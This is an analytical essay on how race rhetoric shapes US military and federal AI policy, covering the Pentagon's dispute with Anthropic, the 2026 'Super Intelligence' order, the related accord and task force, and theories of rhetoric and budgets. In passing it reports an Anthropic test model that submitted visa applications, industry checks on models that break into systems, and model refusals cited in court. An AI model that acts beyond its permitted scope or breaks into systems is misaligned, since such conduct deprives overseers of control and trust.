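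The two courts drew different conclusions from similar incidents. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency and on evidence that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation. The majority found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear losing lives if a model refused to cooperate in combat. Lin discussed a case in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the refusals. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that he had no objection to the operation she considered. The dissenting judge in Washington, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the 2018 law requires malice too.

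Both rulings can be right about the statutes, which are worded differently, but they disagree about the motive. The D.C. Circuit majority held that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term and that the company's public advocacy played no part. The ultimatum partly supports this view, since Hegseth tied the designation to the contract term two days before Amodei publicly refused. Later evidence better supports Lin's view. Hegseth's announcement is mostly about the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael's memorandum lists Anthropic's conduct in the press among the reasons for the higher risk.

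Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad significance, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. That day Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's repost of the interview, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). For now the designation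 under the 2018 law stands, and Lin's permanent injunction blocks the other designation.

### How extraordinary the measures were

The Anthropic case meets the test of exception more clearly than anything in Strategic Computing or Genesis. The administrative-law blog Notice & Comment points out that the Pentagon used a rarely invoked statute when it could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* adds that a tool traditionally meant for hostile or compromised suppliers may now reach American companies whose restrictions hinder the military. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, the exception will become part of ordinary law, as Basaran found had happened with airport waiting zones.

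The order of events does not match the Copenhagen School's sequence, because the government acted first and the judges decided afterwards whether to accept its reasons. Still, the judges were an audience that could refuse, unlike the handful of legislators who knew about the atomic bomb. Many outsiders tried to influence them. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows briefs supporting Anthropic from retired senior officers, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google. A think tank aligned with Trump later backed the Pentagon.

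Officials did not consistently treat Anthropic as a danger. In April, while the Pentagon was defending the designation in court, White House officials were discussing collaboration on Mythos, the company's new model for finding software vulnerabilities. According to news reports cited in Lin's order, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it.

Talk of an AI race played a small part in the dispute. When Trump and Hegseth announced the ban, they wrote about the lives of troops and who commands the armed forces, and neither mentioned China or a race. The D.C. Circuit's April order relied on a war already under way, as the atomic bomb's funding had. Since the Pentagon had also demanded "all lawful uses" before Hegseth wrote his memorandum, the dispute is weak evidence that the language of a race set his priorities, though it is better evidence of how far officials will go once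 a priority is in place.

### Does talk of a race lower safety standards?

Nine months before the memorandum, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argued that this kind of language weakens the standards for military systems. Both researchers were at the AI Now Institute, a group critical of the AI industry. The paper starts from the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had helped develop the Hiroshima bomb and later worked on nuclear power. Starr distinguished the amount of harm a society will tolerate from the threshold at which someone has to act. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people accept in everyday life.

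Engineers can design a protective system to meet a target failure rate. Of the four standard safety levels, the strictest allows at most one failure in every 10,000 times the system is needed, and the loosest allows one in ten. To show that a design meets its level, engineers write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a specific use in a specific setting.

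Society has not agreed on such a number for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have filled the gap with their own standards, and have justified haste by citing a race with China and speculative dangers to humanity. The companies have also borrowed terms from safety engineering and changed their meaning. In a "safety case", a company may claim that its model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without defining the term or giving a probability. General tests of a model's abilities have also replaced tests for particular jobs. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design, because a certificate for aircraft in general would be meaningless. The two researchers think a general certificate would be just as meaningless for a model that helps select targets.

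They expect this to harm the armed forces. Commercial models bring new weaknesses into military networks, since an enemy might tamper with the data or software behind them. A military that adopted them quickly to stay ahead of China could become easier for China to attack. The Navy's chief information officer had already warned that such models were "not recommended for operational use cases".

Their evidence is mostly about definitions. They show that companies use the old terms loosely and that advocates of speed cite China, but they do not compare a threshold before and after talk of a race began. Their example also complicates the argument, because Starr developed his strict methods during an arms race with the Soviet Union. They would reply that elected bodies and regulators set the thresholds then. But the period was less open than that suggests, because the Atomic Energy Act of 1946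 kept much of the relevant information secret, and the public was judging risks it could not fully see.

Hegseth's memorandum is stronger evidence for Khlaaf and Myers West's conclusion than most of what they had in 2025. He names testing and certification as obstacles and lets a board waive rules that are not in statutes, which may include the Pentagon's own safety standards. His 30-day rule gives testers about a month with each new model unless the developer shares it early. But Khlaaf and Myers West had mostly blamed the industry, and Hegseth was a government official relaxing the government's own standards.

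The Anthropic dispute fits their account even less well. Anthropic said its product was not reliable enough to kill people unsupervised, and the Pentagon wanted the restriction on that use removed. Starr would probably not have sided fully with either. He thought that in a democracy technical experts should measure risks and leave the decision to others, which supports Hegseth's complaint about executives with a veto. But he also warned that military organisations give too little weight to harm to individuals. His approach would have left decisions about autonomous killing to elected representatives, whereas a company and a cabinet secretary tried to settle the matter through a contract.

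### The case for haste

Hegseth and Michael think a slow Pentagon is more dangerous than an imperfect model. In his January speech, reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said the Pentagon would now treat barriers to testing, contracting and data sharing as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports Michael's view that the department has historically used too little AI. If members of a unit die in an attack that a tool still awaiting approval would have warned them about, their deaths are a result of the delay. A safety case for the tool would not count those deaths, because it covers only the harm the tool itself might do.

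DARPA made a similar point in 1983 with its story of the radar that could not adapt. Software that can't be updated quickly may be useless against an enemy who adapts. The argument is strongest for tools that are easy to correct, such as a program that sorts maintenance records, and weakest for Agent Network, where an error in the "kill chain" could kill the wrong people before anyone noticed.

The Pentagon's arguments in court are also hard to reconcile with its push for speed. Its lawyers in California dropped the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use, then argued that the company might slip something harmful into an update. Yet Hegseth had ordered officials to install every supplier's new versions within 30 days of release. If suppliers could do damage through updates, his rule gives them more opportunities to do so and leaves officials less time to catch it.

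The harm from delay also depends on how close the rival is. Hegseth says the United States leads but does not say by how much or how fast anyone is catching up. A large lead would allow more time for testing, while a lead of a few weeks might justify some of the risks he wants to take. Any estimate the Pentagon has is probably classified, so outsiders cannot tell which is the case.

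## The American government's change from "AI" to "Super Intelligence" in autumn 2026

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). It requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Hegseth's January memorandum had combined talk of a race with deadlines and contract terms, so it is hard to tell what effect the talk had. The order changed the wording on a known date without changing any program, so an analyst can check whether an office that existed before then does anything different under its new name.

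Trump had already used the term before the order. In a speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September, he complained that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, used the term at the Security Council the next day. On the morning of the order, Trump said of the technology, "it's not artificial. It's very powerful."

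### What the order requires

*What's In A Name?* (2026), a guide for companies by the law firm Arnold & Porter, concludes that the order changes very little for now. Agencies must use the new terms in letters, websites, reports and other documents that are not statutes, and the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old ones. Existing regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording. The order places no duty on private companies and sets no penalties. Hart's distinction between recitals and operative clauses applies in an unusual way here, because the order's operative clauses change the wording of recitals in other government documents.

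Until Congress decides otherwise, "Super Intelligence" has the same legal meaning as "artificial intelligence". Since 2021, federal law has defined artificial intelligence as, roughly, any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people set. A program that sorts a tax office's mail could therefore qualify. AI researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, which do not exist yet. *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts find the government's term "more aspirational than accurate".

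The order's requirement for a new legal definition of Super Intelligence could matter more. The president's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to draft the definition and to advise whether it should modify, expand or replace the definition of AI, and which other statutes Congress would need to amend. DNA India's *Trump renames AI as 'Super Intelligence'* says the draft will go to Congress, but Arnold & Porter's lawyers read the order as sending it to the president.

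It is not publicly known whether the adviser met the deadline. The order does not require anyone to publish the draft, so Trump could have received it even if no text is public.

Only Congress can enact a new definition. If it did, the change of name could begin to have legal effects, because laws on AI apply to whatever the definition covers. A definition limited to the most capable models could take ordinary software out of those laws, while a wider one could bring in products that nobody now thinks of as AI.

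### Why the new name is not a securitizing move

In his stated reasons for the order, Trump argues that American technology has outgrown a 70-year-old term and that today's systems "amplify human ingenuity", in the passage DNA India quotes. The White House said the change recognised an "immense opportunity", according to Yeni Safak's *Trump orders federal use of 'super intelligence' over 'AI'*. Trump presents the technology as powerful in these reasons, but he names no threat and nothing that needs protecting, and he makes no claim to exceptional measures.

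Officials came closer to describing a threat when they talked about which country would lead. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", as quoted in Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge, and Clayton told *The Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high", according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). This is superiority rhetoric, but Clayton did not say in that remark what would happen to a country that came second. To make it a claim about survival, he would have to argue, as Aschenbrenner did, that the winner could disarm everyone else.

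The name might still make it easier to convince people of such a claim later. The Copenhagen School thought that audiences accept a threat more readily if it has a frightening history, and researchers have long used the word "superintelligence" in arguments about human extinction. An official who wanted emergency powers could point out that the government already recognises superintelligence as a fact.

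But the order may also weaken the term. On the day he signed it, Trump launched America.gov, a website that answers questions about government services using Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. If that counts as Super Intelligence, many people who hear that superintelligence could end the world will think the warning is about software like this.

On 8 October, Trump posted that the White House considers anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" instead of "Super Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY", though he did not mention a penalty. That description would have included Clayton, who was still calling the technology AI when he spoke to reporters on the day of the order.

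### The accord and the Force

Also on 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised four layers of checks:

- internal controls on what their models can do in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, and on whether the models break into systems they should not
- an internal team to verify that the controls work
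- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board to receive the reports

The accord is voluntary, although Trump calls it "morally binding". *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The promises may still have some force. Arnold & Porter warn that regulators can bring a deceptive-practices case against a company that breaks a public commitment, and the accord allows for Congress or agencies to turn the checks into rules later.

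Auditors and board committees fit what Corry called the logic of risk. The companies' leaders mostly talked about confidence in their products, though Dario Amodei of Anthropic also said, "we can win safely", without naming an opponent. Four days earlier, the D.C. Circuit had upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In the same week, the government was treating the company as both a danger to military systems and a partner in making AI safe.

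The Super Intelligence Force looks more like a security body. Clayton leads it with Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who fought Anthropic over its contract; Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists Vance and Hegseth as members, and Carter's (2026) *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* also names Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Clayton has to develop "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats" (quoted in Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*).

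The Force adopted its charter on 15 October and must report to Trump within 120 days, by 12 February 2027. Hindustan Times lists cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of excessive regulation among the report's subjects. According to press accounts of the charter, the Force will also consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass their models' safeguards.

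Some of this is weaker evidence of substance than it seems. Clayton had been director of national intelligence for only two months when Trump chose him. He had earlier chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, and he says he wants to learn from how that agency and the Federal Reserve manage risk. The White House has disclosed no budget or new legal powers for the Force. STL.News reports that the Force will look for ways to respond better to incidents under existing authorities. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that at its first meeting the Force commissioned a study from the president's science advisers and discussed no new laws or rules.

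The new vocabulary did not lead to the Force's creation either. Mint notes that Trump had promised an AI task force a month before he announced this one, and well before his UN speech. Without the renaming, he would presumably have set up a similar body and called it an AI task force.

The Force's leaders do have powers through their other jobs. Ferguson's agency can sue companies, and Michael's department can exclude a supplier, as it had done with Anthropic. Stan reports that in October the four leaders warned laboratories against reporting incidents late, fixing them poorly or refusing to take responsibility. These existing powers gave the companies reason to listen, even though the warning was not backed by any new rule.

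Michael is also building the system through which laboratories will report breaches, hacks and other incidents. The Force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. In November Michael was still publicly calling Anthropic a supply chain risk, so a laboratory deciding how much to tell him has to consider what else he might do with the information. If the reports went to intelligence agencies and became classified, outsiders would lose much of the evidence they need to judge how serious the threats are. The Force would then have increased secrecy without anyone declaring an emergency, much as the Paris School would expect.

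### The same offices under a new name

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office is the best place to look for an effect of the word itself. It was already carrying out projects from the January memorandum when the Pentagon renamed it the Superintelligence Office in November. *Pentagon renames AI office the Superintelligence Office*, UA.News' summary of a report by the trade publication Breaking Defense, reports that the office's mission is unchanged. The office keeps GenAI.mil and Maven Smart System, which analyses intelligence and helps find targets. Existing programs, requests for bids and partnerships continue without interruption. The clearest change is a new web domain, SI.mil.

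Cameron Stanley, the head of the office, said that the department was moving from experimental prototypes to "sovereign superintelligence" in order to ensure military superiority in every domain. The Pentagon had already promised in January to become the world's undisputed AI-enabled fighting force, and Stanley announced what sounds like a much larger ambition for the same programs.

When the Energy Department announced new Genesis Mission awards in October, it said they would "advance Super Intelligence", but most of the money went to civilian science that researchers would have wanted to do whichever term the government used.

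At the Justice Department, officials did more than change a title. A memorandum of 13 October, which the department announced on 5 November, created a Super Intelligence Task Force. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), another law firm's guide, the task force will:

- organise the department's criminal and civil enforcement on AI, and keep its offices from getting in each other's way
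- recommend which cases to give priority
- write guidance on when to prosecute and how to judge a company's compliance
- advise on legislation that promotes innovation "without burdensome regulation"
- deal with the Super Intelligence Force on the department's behalf

It also took over the staff and cases of an AI task force set up in January to challenge state AI laws. This fits the argument that race rhetoric serves to block regulation.

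The memorandum lists foreign states and transnational criminal groups among those who might misuse SI, so it names possible enemies. Its remedies are investigations and prosecutions, the department's ordinary work. Prosecutors must notify the task force of AI cases if it asks, but Bracewell finds no express requirement that they get its approval. The wider remit is a real change, though it does not depend on the technology being superintelligent.

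So far, the change appears to be in name only. But two months is a short time, and agencies were still working with budgets and contracts that officials had planned before September. The fiscal 2028 budget request, due in early 2027, will be the first that agencies finish under the new name. If the Superintelligence Office asked to move money from GenAI.mil and data platforms to training a model meant to outperform people at everything, that would show the new name had begun to affect spending plans.

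A finding that the new name had no effect would also be limited evidence, because Trump changed what agencies call the technology but not the alleged rival. Pentagon officials cited a race both before and after the order. The renaming can therefore help test whether a grander name redirects a program, but it cannot show what the Pentagon would do if its leaders stopped talking about a race.

Contractors may spread the term "Super Intelligence" further. The law firm Arnold & Porter advises companies to think carefully about the terms they use in proposals and filings, because the executive branch says it will not acknowledge the old ones. A company that wants a federal contract therefore has an obvious reason to relabel its existing AI products as "Super Intelligence".

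### Democrats and the new Congress

Trump could make his own officials use the new vocabulary, but he would need Congress to pass a new statutory definition and to impose most new duties on laboratories. Democrats objected mainly that he had not sought Congress's approval for the Force. Lori Trahan, a member of the House, told CNN that it lacked a durable strategy authorized by Congress. Her colleague Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce concrete protections or serve as a public-relations exercise.

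In November voters gave both chambers to the Democrats, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Much of that concern was local. According to Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, voters across the country decided roughly 45 local ballot measures about data centres and passed about 33 restrictive ones, mostly because of electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. These votes are therefore poor evidence of what people think about superintelligence.

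The legislators who will sit from January have several competing plans. Trahan is rewriting a bill called the FRONTIER Act to require more reporting of safety incidents, and audits and disclosure when companies use AI to build new AI with little human involvement. A new bipartisan House caucus wants to curb the dangers of AI without giving up American leadership. Lau and colleagues also report that the House leaders of both parties backed putting chip export limits in the annual defence bill. Many members evidently take competition with China seriously, but the push for those limits came from a scandal at Nvidia and did not depend on what the White House calls the technology.

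After the election, Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat from Arizona, called for a pause in advanced AI development, federal regulation, and a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar had already introduced bills in the Senate and House that would stop the training of systems using more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations until a federal review process was working. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The bills will lapse when the outgoing Congress ends, and their sponsors would have to introduce them again. The Democrats are also well short of the two-thirds majorities they would need to override a veto.

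The bills would impose harsher measures than any the Force has proposed, but they aim to stop the technology, while Trump wants to lead in it. The renaming makes this disagreement harder to follow because Ansari wants to outlaw superintelligence, and the executive branch now uses almost the same word for software on its own websites. A limit stated in computing operations avoids the confusion, since it applies to a system regardless of its name.

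### Beijing's "AI Dialogue"

China had to respond to the new term before the order was issued. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two countries and said both sides had agreed to the term. Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term, but in its statement the next day it called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

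Chinese officials may have used the ordinary name for reasons other than alarm, such as because they preferred it or because they wanted to avoid suggesting that they were negotiating about a technology they have not publicly set out to build.

The name could still mislead a Chinese analyst reporting on American intentions. A literal reader would conclude that the Pentagon now has an office for superintelligence, and that its head promises to use superintelligence for military superiority. The order's definition and the unchanged list of programs show that he means existing software, but an analyst has to read beyond the headline to find them. If the United States did start a project to build AI far more capable than people, officials would probably announce it in the words they already use for a chatbot. Foreign governments would then have to look at chips, electricity and staff to tell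 the difference.

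## When superiority rhetoric fixes a program's priorities and when it does not

People used superiority rhetoric in all seven cases, but the four tests give very different results.

| Case | Acceptance | Exception | Allocation | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | A few officials and congressional leaders agreed; most of Congress did not know | Hidden budget and wartime secrecy, which later became law | Mostly factories whose only wartime customer was the military | Outlasted the German threat; slowed after Japan's surrender |
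| Strategic Computing | Congress agreed in public | Almost none | Under 15% of first-year money for military products | Same research when the stated enemy changed |
| China's 2017 plan | Provinces and firms responded; their belief is unproven | Little by Chinese standards | Industry and domestic administration; military share unknown | Many provincial plans were older than the national one |
| 2024 calls for an AGI project | Congress left the program out of two defence acts | Requested, not granted | No program | No program |
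| Genesis Mission | Appropriators liked it but refused to move the money | None so far | 20 of 33 challenges civilian; most of the money impossible to sort | Too early |
| Pentagon AI strategy | Officials had to obey; two courts disagreed about Anthropic | Waiver board; exclusion of an American supplier | Military by design; no published total | Too early, though one key demand came before the strategy |
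| "Super Intelligence" | Agencies adopted the name on orders | None | No visible change | Same programs under the new name; same alleged rival |

Of the seven cases, the atomic bomb is the only one in which alarm about a rival clearly created a military program that would not otherwise have existed. The Pentagon's AI strategy is just as military, but the Pentagon was already buying AI for war, so the talk of a race explains little of it. This makes it hard to judge a program by its speeches. A general running a war hardly needs to mention a rival to get equipment, whereas a research manager who wants better chips may need to mention one often. In these cases, heavy use of the rhetoric suggests, if anything, that it is being used to justify a program wanted for other reasons, though seven cases are too few to establish a rule.

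Audience acceptance is a poor guide to whether superiority rhetoric fixes a program's priorities. Congress knew far more about Strategic Computing than it had about the atomic bomb project, yet Strategic Computing was much less military. Exceptional measures are a better guide, since the bomb project's hidden budget and the exclusion of Anthropic both belong to programs with a real military purpose. But the United States was fighting a war both times, which could explain both the exceptional measures and the military purpose.

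The most informative comparison is between parts of Strategic Computing, because they shared the same speeches, agency and Congress. Demonstration deadlines determined what the land vehicle's engineers worked on, while the research on chips and parallel computers went on roughly as Robert Kahn had planned. So the rhetoric decided what people worked on only when someone turned it into a commitment that someone else could enforce.

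### How words come to bind

Congress can fix a program's priorities with an earmark or a statute. An American agency may spend an appropriation only on the purposes Congress gave it. If Congress appropriates money for "autonomous vehicles", an agency head who would rather spend it on better chips has to ask Congress to change the law. But if the money is for "research" and the agency head mentioned vehicles only in his testimony, he can spend it on chips instead. Annual appropriations lapse, but other statutes stay in force until Congress changes them, which is why the secrecy rules of 1946 lasted for decades.

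Classification fixes a program's priorities by removing the alternatives. Once officials classify a result, companies cannot sell it and universities cannot build on it, so the armed forces can end up as the only customer for a technology with many other uses. A manager who wants to put the work to civilian use must first persuade someone to release it. American power companies could not enter nuclear energy until Congress rewrote the law in 1954.

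The choice of staff and contractors affects a program's priorities more slowly. DARPA got cautious engineering from Martin Marietta and riskier experiments from Carnegie Mellon. A program that hires weapons engineers will receive proposals for weapons, and contractors with a factory to keep open have a reason to defend the program after the rival is gone. Excluding a supplier also changes what an agency can buy, because only firms that accepted its terms remain.

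Performance measures hold people to what is measured, which is seldom superiority itself. DARPA could measure how fast a vehicle followed a road but not whether the vehicle put the army ahead of the Soviet Union, so a team could meet every milestone without changing the military balance.

Contract terms are probably the most exact of these instruments, because a court can enforce them. The Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause contains no reference to a race, and a future secretary who never talks about one will still inherit every contract that includes the clause.

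### Holding speakers to their own arguments

Speakers can also become trapped by their own earlier statements. Schimmelfennig's *The Community Trap* describes how this happened to the European Union, which opened membership talks with five Central and Eastern European countries in March 1998. Self-interest does not explain the decision. When the question arose, the Union had twelve members, and only Britain, Denmark and Germany wanted an early commitment. Spain, Greece, Portugal and Ireland stood to lose farm payments and regional aid. The applicants had little bargaining power because most of them did 40 to 65 percent of their trade with the EU, while the region accounted for no more than about 5 percent of EU members' external trade.

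The applicants did have forty years of Western speeches to quote. The Community's founding treaty gave "any European state" the right to apply, and its leaders had praised a united Europe throughout the Cold War, when doing so required nothing of them. After 1989 the applicants and their supporters asked the members to keep their word. Governments that disliked enlargement could not oppose it openly without damaging their reputations, so they stopped objecting, though they had not changed their minds.

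Schimmelfennig calls this strategic use of shared norms rhetorical action. It works on people who have already declared support for a standard and care about their reputation. A clear standard is harder to evade because it leaves less room for reinterpretation. He concedes that he has no direct evidence of what the governments felt, and that the main sign of success is the absence of certain speeches. Silence can have other causes, so this is the weakest part of his argument.

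Ronald Krebs and Patrick Jackson, in *Twisting tongues and twisting arms*, similarly treat rhetoric as a means of coercion. They think explanations based on persuasion have both theoretical and methodological problems. If they are right, an analyst of a budget hearing needs to know only whether a legislator could answer the warning about China in a way his colleagues and voters would accept, not whether he believed the warning.

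A member of Congress could try to trap American officials in this way by asking why those who call the contest with China decisive have also let Nvidia sell it advanced chips. But the trap is weaker here because "superiority", like the Pentagon's undefined goal of an "undisputed" AI-enabled force, is much vaguer than a treaty rule about who may apply. Secrecy weakens it further, because critics who cannot see a program's results cannot shame officials for falling short of their promises.

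Speeches alone have not been enough, even in Europe. The Loop's *The geopolitical turn in enlargement discourse* warns that talk of EU enlargement will leave candidate countries frustrated and the Union hesitant unless concrete institutional steps follow.

### How talk and action stay apart

Renaming existing work is the easiest way to satisfy a demand for military AI without changing the work itself. China's provinces renamed their older plans, and the Energy Department renamed a health partnership from 2016. An analyst can often detect renaming by finding the earliest document that describes the project. The new name may still have consequences if the project also comes under new security rules.

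Vague goals help a program survive unmet promises. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that technologies with generic uses recover from disappointment more easily than narrowly defined products such as insulin, because promoters of a generic technology can change direction or rebrand. AGI is at the opposite extreme from insulin, since its promoters place the transformation in an undefined future where nobody can check it. The paper is theoretical and relies on statements by AGI's promoters, so it cannot show how common this is. Its argument also fits some promoters badly. Leopold Aschenbrenner, for example, gave dates, which allowed a reviewer to check his forecasts two years later.

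DARPA's Strategic Computing program had both specific and vague goals. DARPA set a target speed and distance for its land vehicle, so anyone could see that it fell short. The goal of "machine intelligence" was vague enough that DARPA could drop the hardest parts and continue working on faster computers.

Talk and action on dual-use technology, which has civilian and military uses, can diverge without anyone hiding anything. An official can accurately call the same chip a weapon component at one hearing and a commercial product at the next. Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, thinks the term "dual-use" obscures how governments and firms fight over which label applies. He proposes separating "low" AGI (commercial systems subject to customers' demands and regulation) from "high" AGI (secret state systems for intelligence and war). He expects the two to differ in design and timing, with companies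 following the market and states following "geopolitical time".

That would make military budgets easier to identify, but the Pentagon has not behaved as Max expects. Hegseth's 30-day rule for new commercial models ties at least part of the military to the companies' release schedules.

*Organizing for Inconsistencies* (Brunsson, 1986) explains why an organisation may say one thing and do another for years. Organisations need support from groups that want incompatible things, and they can please one group with what they say, another with what they decide and a third with what they produce. Scholars call this organized hypocrisy.

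In Brunsson's example, voters in a Swedish city wanted a lot of new construction, but the city could afford only one large project. Before an election, leading politicians ranked 44 projects, put a school at the top and campaigned on building it soon. A few weeks after the election they ranked the school next to last. The following year's budget contained four other projects, and the city built one of them, a new town hall.

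An organisation can separate politics from action while its individual members remain quite consistent. Brunsson found that local governments did this by keeping the two to different periods, issues, departments, and outside groups. At DARPA, Robert Cooper dealt with Congress and Kahn's office dealt with researchers, whereas Darío Gil speaks for Genesis to both audiences.

Brunsson also distinguishes implementation, in which politicians decide and administrators are supposed to act, from legitimation, in which administrators ask politicians to approve what they already want to do. He expects legitimation to produce more action, because the people who must do the work want to do it. Kahn's research fits legitimation well, since the military case obtained approval for work he had already chosen. Hegseth's orders are closer to implementation, and his subordinates have many ways to resist those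 they dislike.

Brunsson thinks inconsistency helps organisations survive, while Schimmelfennig thinks opponents can exploit it. *Talk Action Dynamics*, an article on corporate social responsibility, supports Schimmelfennig insofar as it describes gaps between talk and action as a frequent cause of controversy. Both can be right, because a gap causes trouble only if someone knows about it and has a reason to complain. The EU's applicants had a strong reason, but the army probably had a weak one when DARPA gave up on its robot scout, because DARPA had paid little attention to what the army wanted.

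### What a budget cut can reveal

Managers can claim many priorities while money is plentiful, but a budget cut forces them to choose. A hypothetical program spends 30 of its 100 budget units on weapons, and Congress cuts the total to 70. An even cut would leave weapons with 21 units, still 30 percent. If weapons keep all 30 units, their share rises to 43 percent, which suggests that the military aim guided spending, since managers protected it by cutting everything else. If weapons fall to 10 units, their share drops to 14 percent, which suggests that the military aim was mainly a way to present the program.

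Either result could have another explanation. Weapons might keep their 30 units because:

- cancelling the contracts would cost more than finishing them
- the money guards dangerous material, which nobody can stop guarding
- a powerful legislator has the factory in his district
- another agency or a company has taken over the civilian work.

Weapons spending might fall to 10 units because the design work is finished, because the weapon did not work, or because managers moved the spending elsewhere. Suppose they moved 20 units of weapons work into a secret budget. The published accounts would show 10 units out of 70, but the whole program would be spending 30 out of 90 on weapons. The weapons share would have risen from 30 to 33 percent, while readers of the published accounts would conclude that it had fallen. Transfers do happen, as with DARPA's gallium arsenide work, though that one was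 not secret.

The example also works only if the rival is as threatening as before. If the rival has collapsed, managers who sincerely wanted superiority would have good reason to cut weapons first, and a fall to 10 units would show that the program was following its stated aim. And if Congress protects the weapons line by law, that reveals the priorities of Congress, not those of the program's managers.

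Brunsson cites research that found budget processes had little influence on where resources went, and in the Swedish city he studied, three of the four projects in the budget were not carried out that year. An analyst should therefore compare actual rather than planned spending. Strategic Computing received a third less than planned in 1985, so an analyst could make this comparison with real figures from its accounts before and after the shortfall.

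### Rhetoric as a case against regulation

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that talk of an AI race is used to oppose regulation. This suggests a third reading, in which the rhetoric mainly frees companies outside the program from rules. The allocation test would miss this benefit because it does not appear in any budget.

Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the policy of winning the AI race first and regulating later. Its supporters believe that each month of extra speed does more for national security than safety oversight would. His evidence is mostly statements that politicians and companies made while arguing for policies they wanted. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". OpenAI told the government that state AI laws could undermine national security, and Google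 asked for federal law to override them. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, but it did not become law.

For the policy to make sense, Abiri says, three assumptions must hold:

- A short period of unregulated speed produces a lasting lead.
- Regulation slows developers enough to matter in the race.
- Being first adds more to security than hasty deployment takes away.

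He has the most evidence against the first. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. Private investment in AI in 2024 was about $109 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China. If that much more investment produced such a small lead, dropping a safety rule is unlikely to produce a large one.

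Aschenbrenner could accept those figures and still disagree, because he thinks a short lead in superintelligence would be decisive. Abiri acknowledges that the case for racing depends on what a temporary advantage delivers. On the second assumption, he notes that much of the research on regulation and innovation is about environmental rules, which may be a poor guide to AI rules.

Some of Abiri's examples also count against his argument. He quotes Anthropic's request that the government remove barriers to rapid AI deployment, but the same submission asked for federal agencies able to assess powerful models. Dario Amodei warned Congress of grave threats to national security at a hearing on principles for regulation. Officials and executives can use fear of a threat to argue for rules as well as against them. Abiri finds a narrower version of the policy in China, where the final 2023 rules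 on generative AI dropped a blanket licensing requirement but kept security assessments and strict controls on content.

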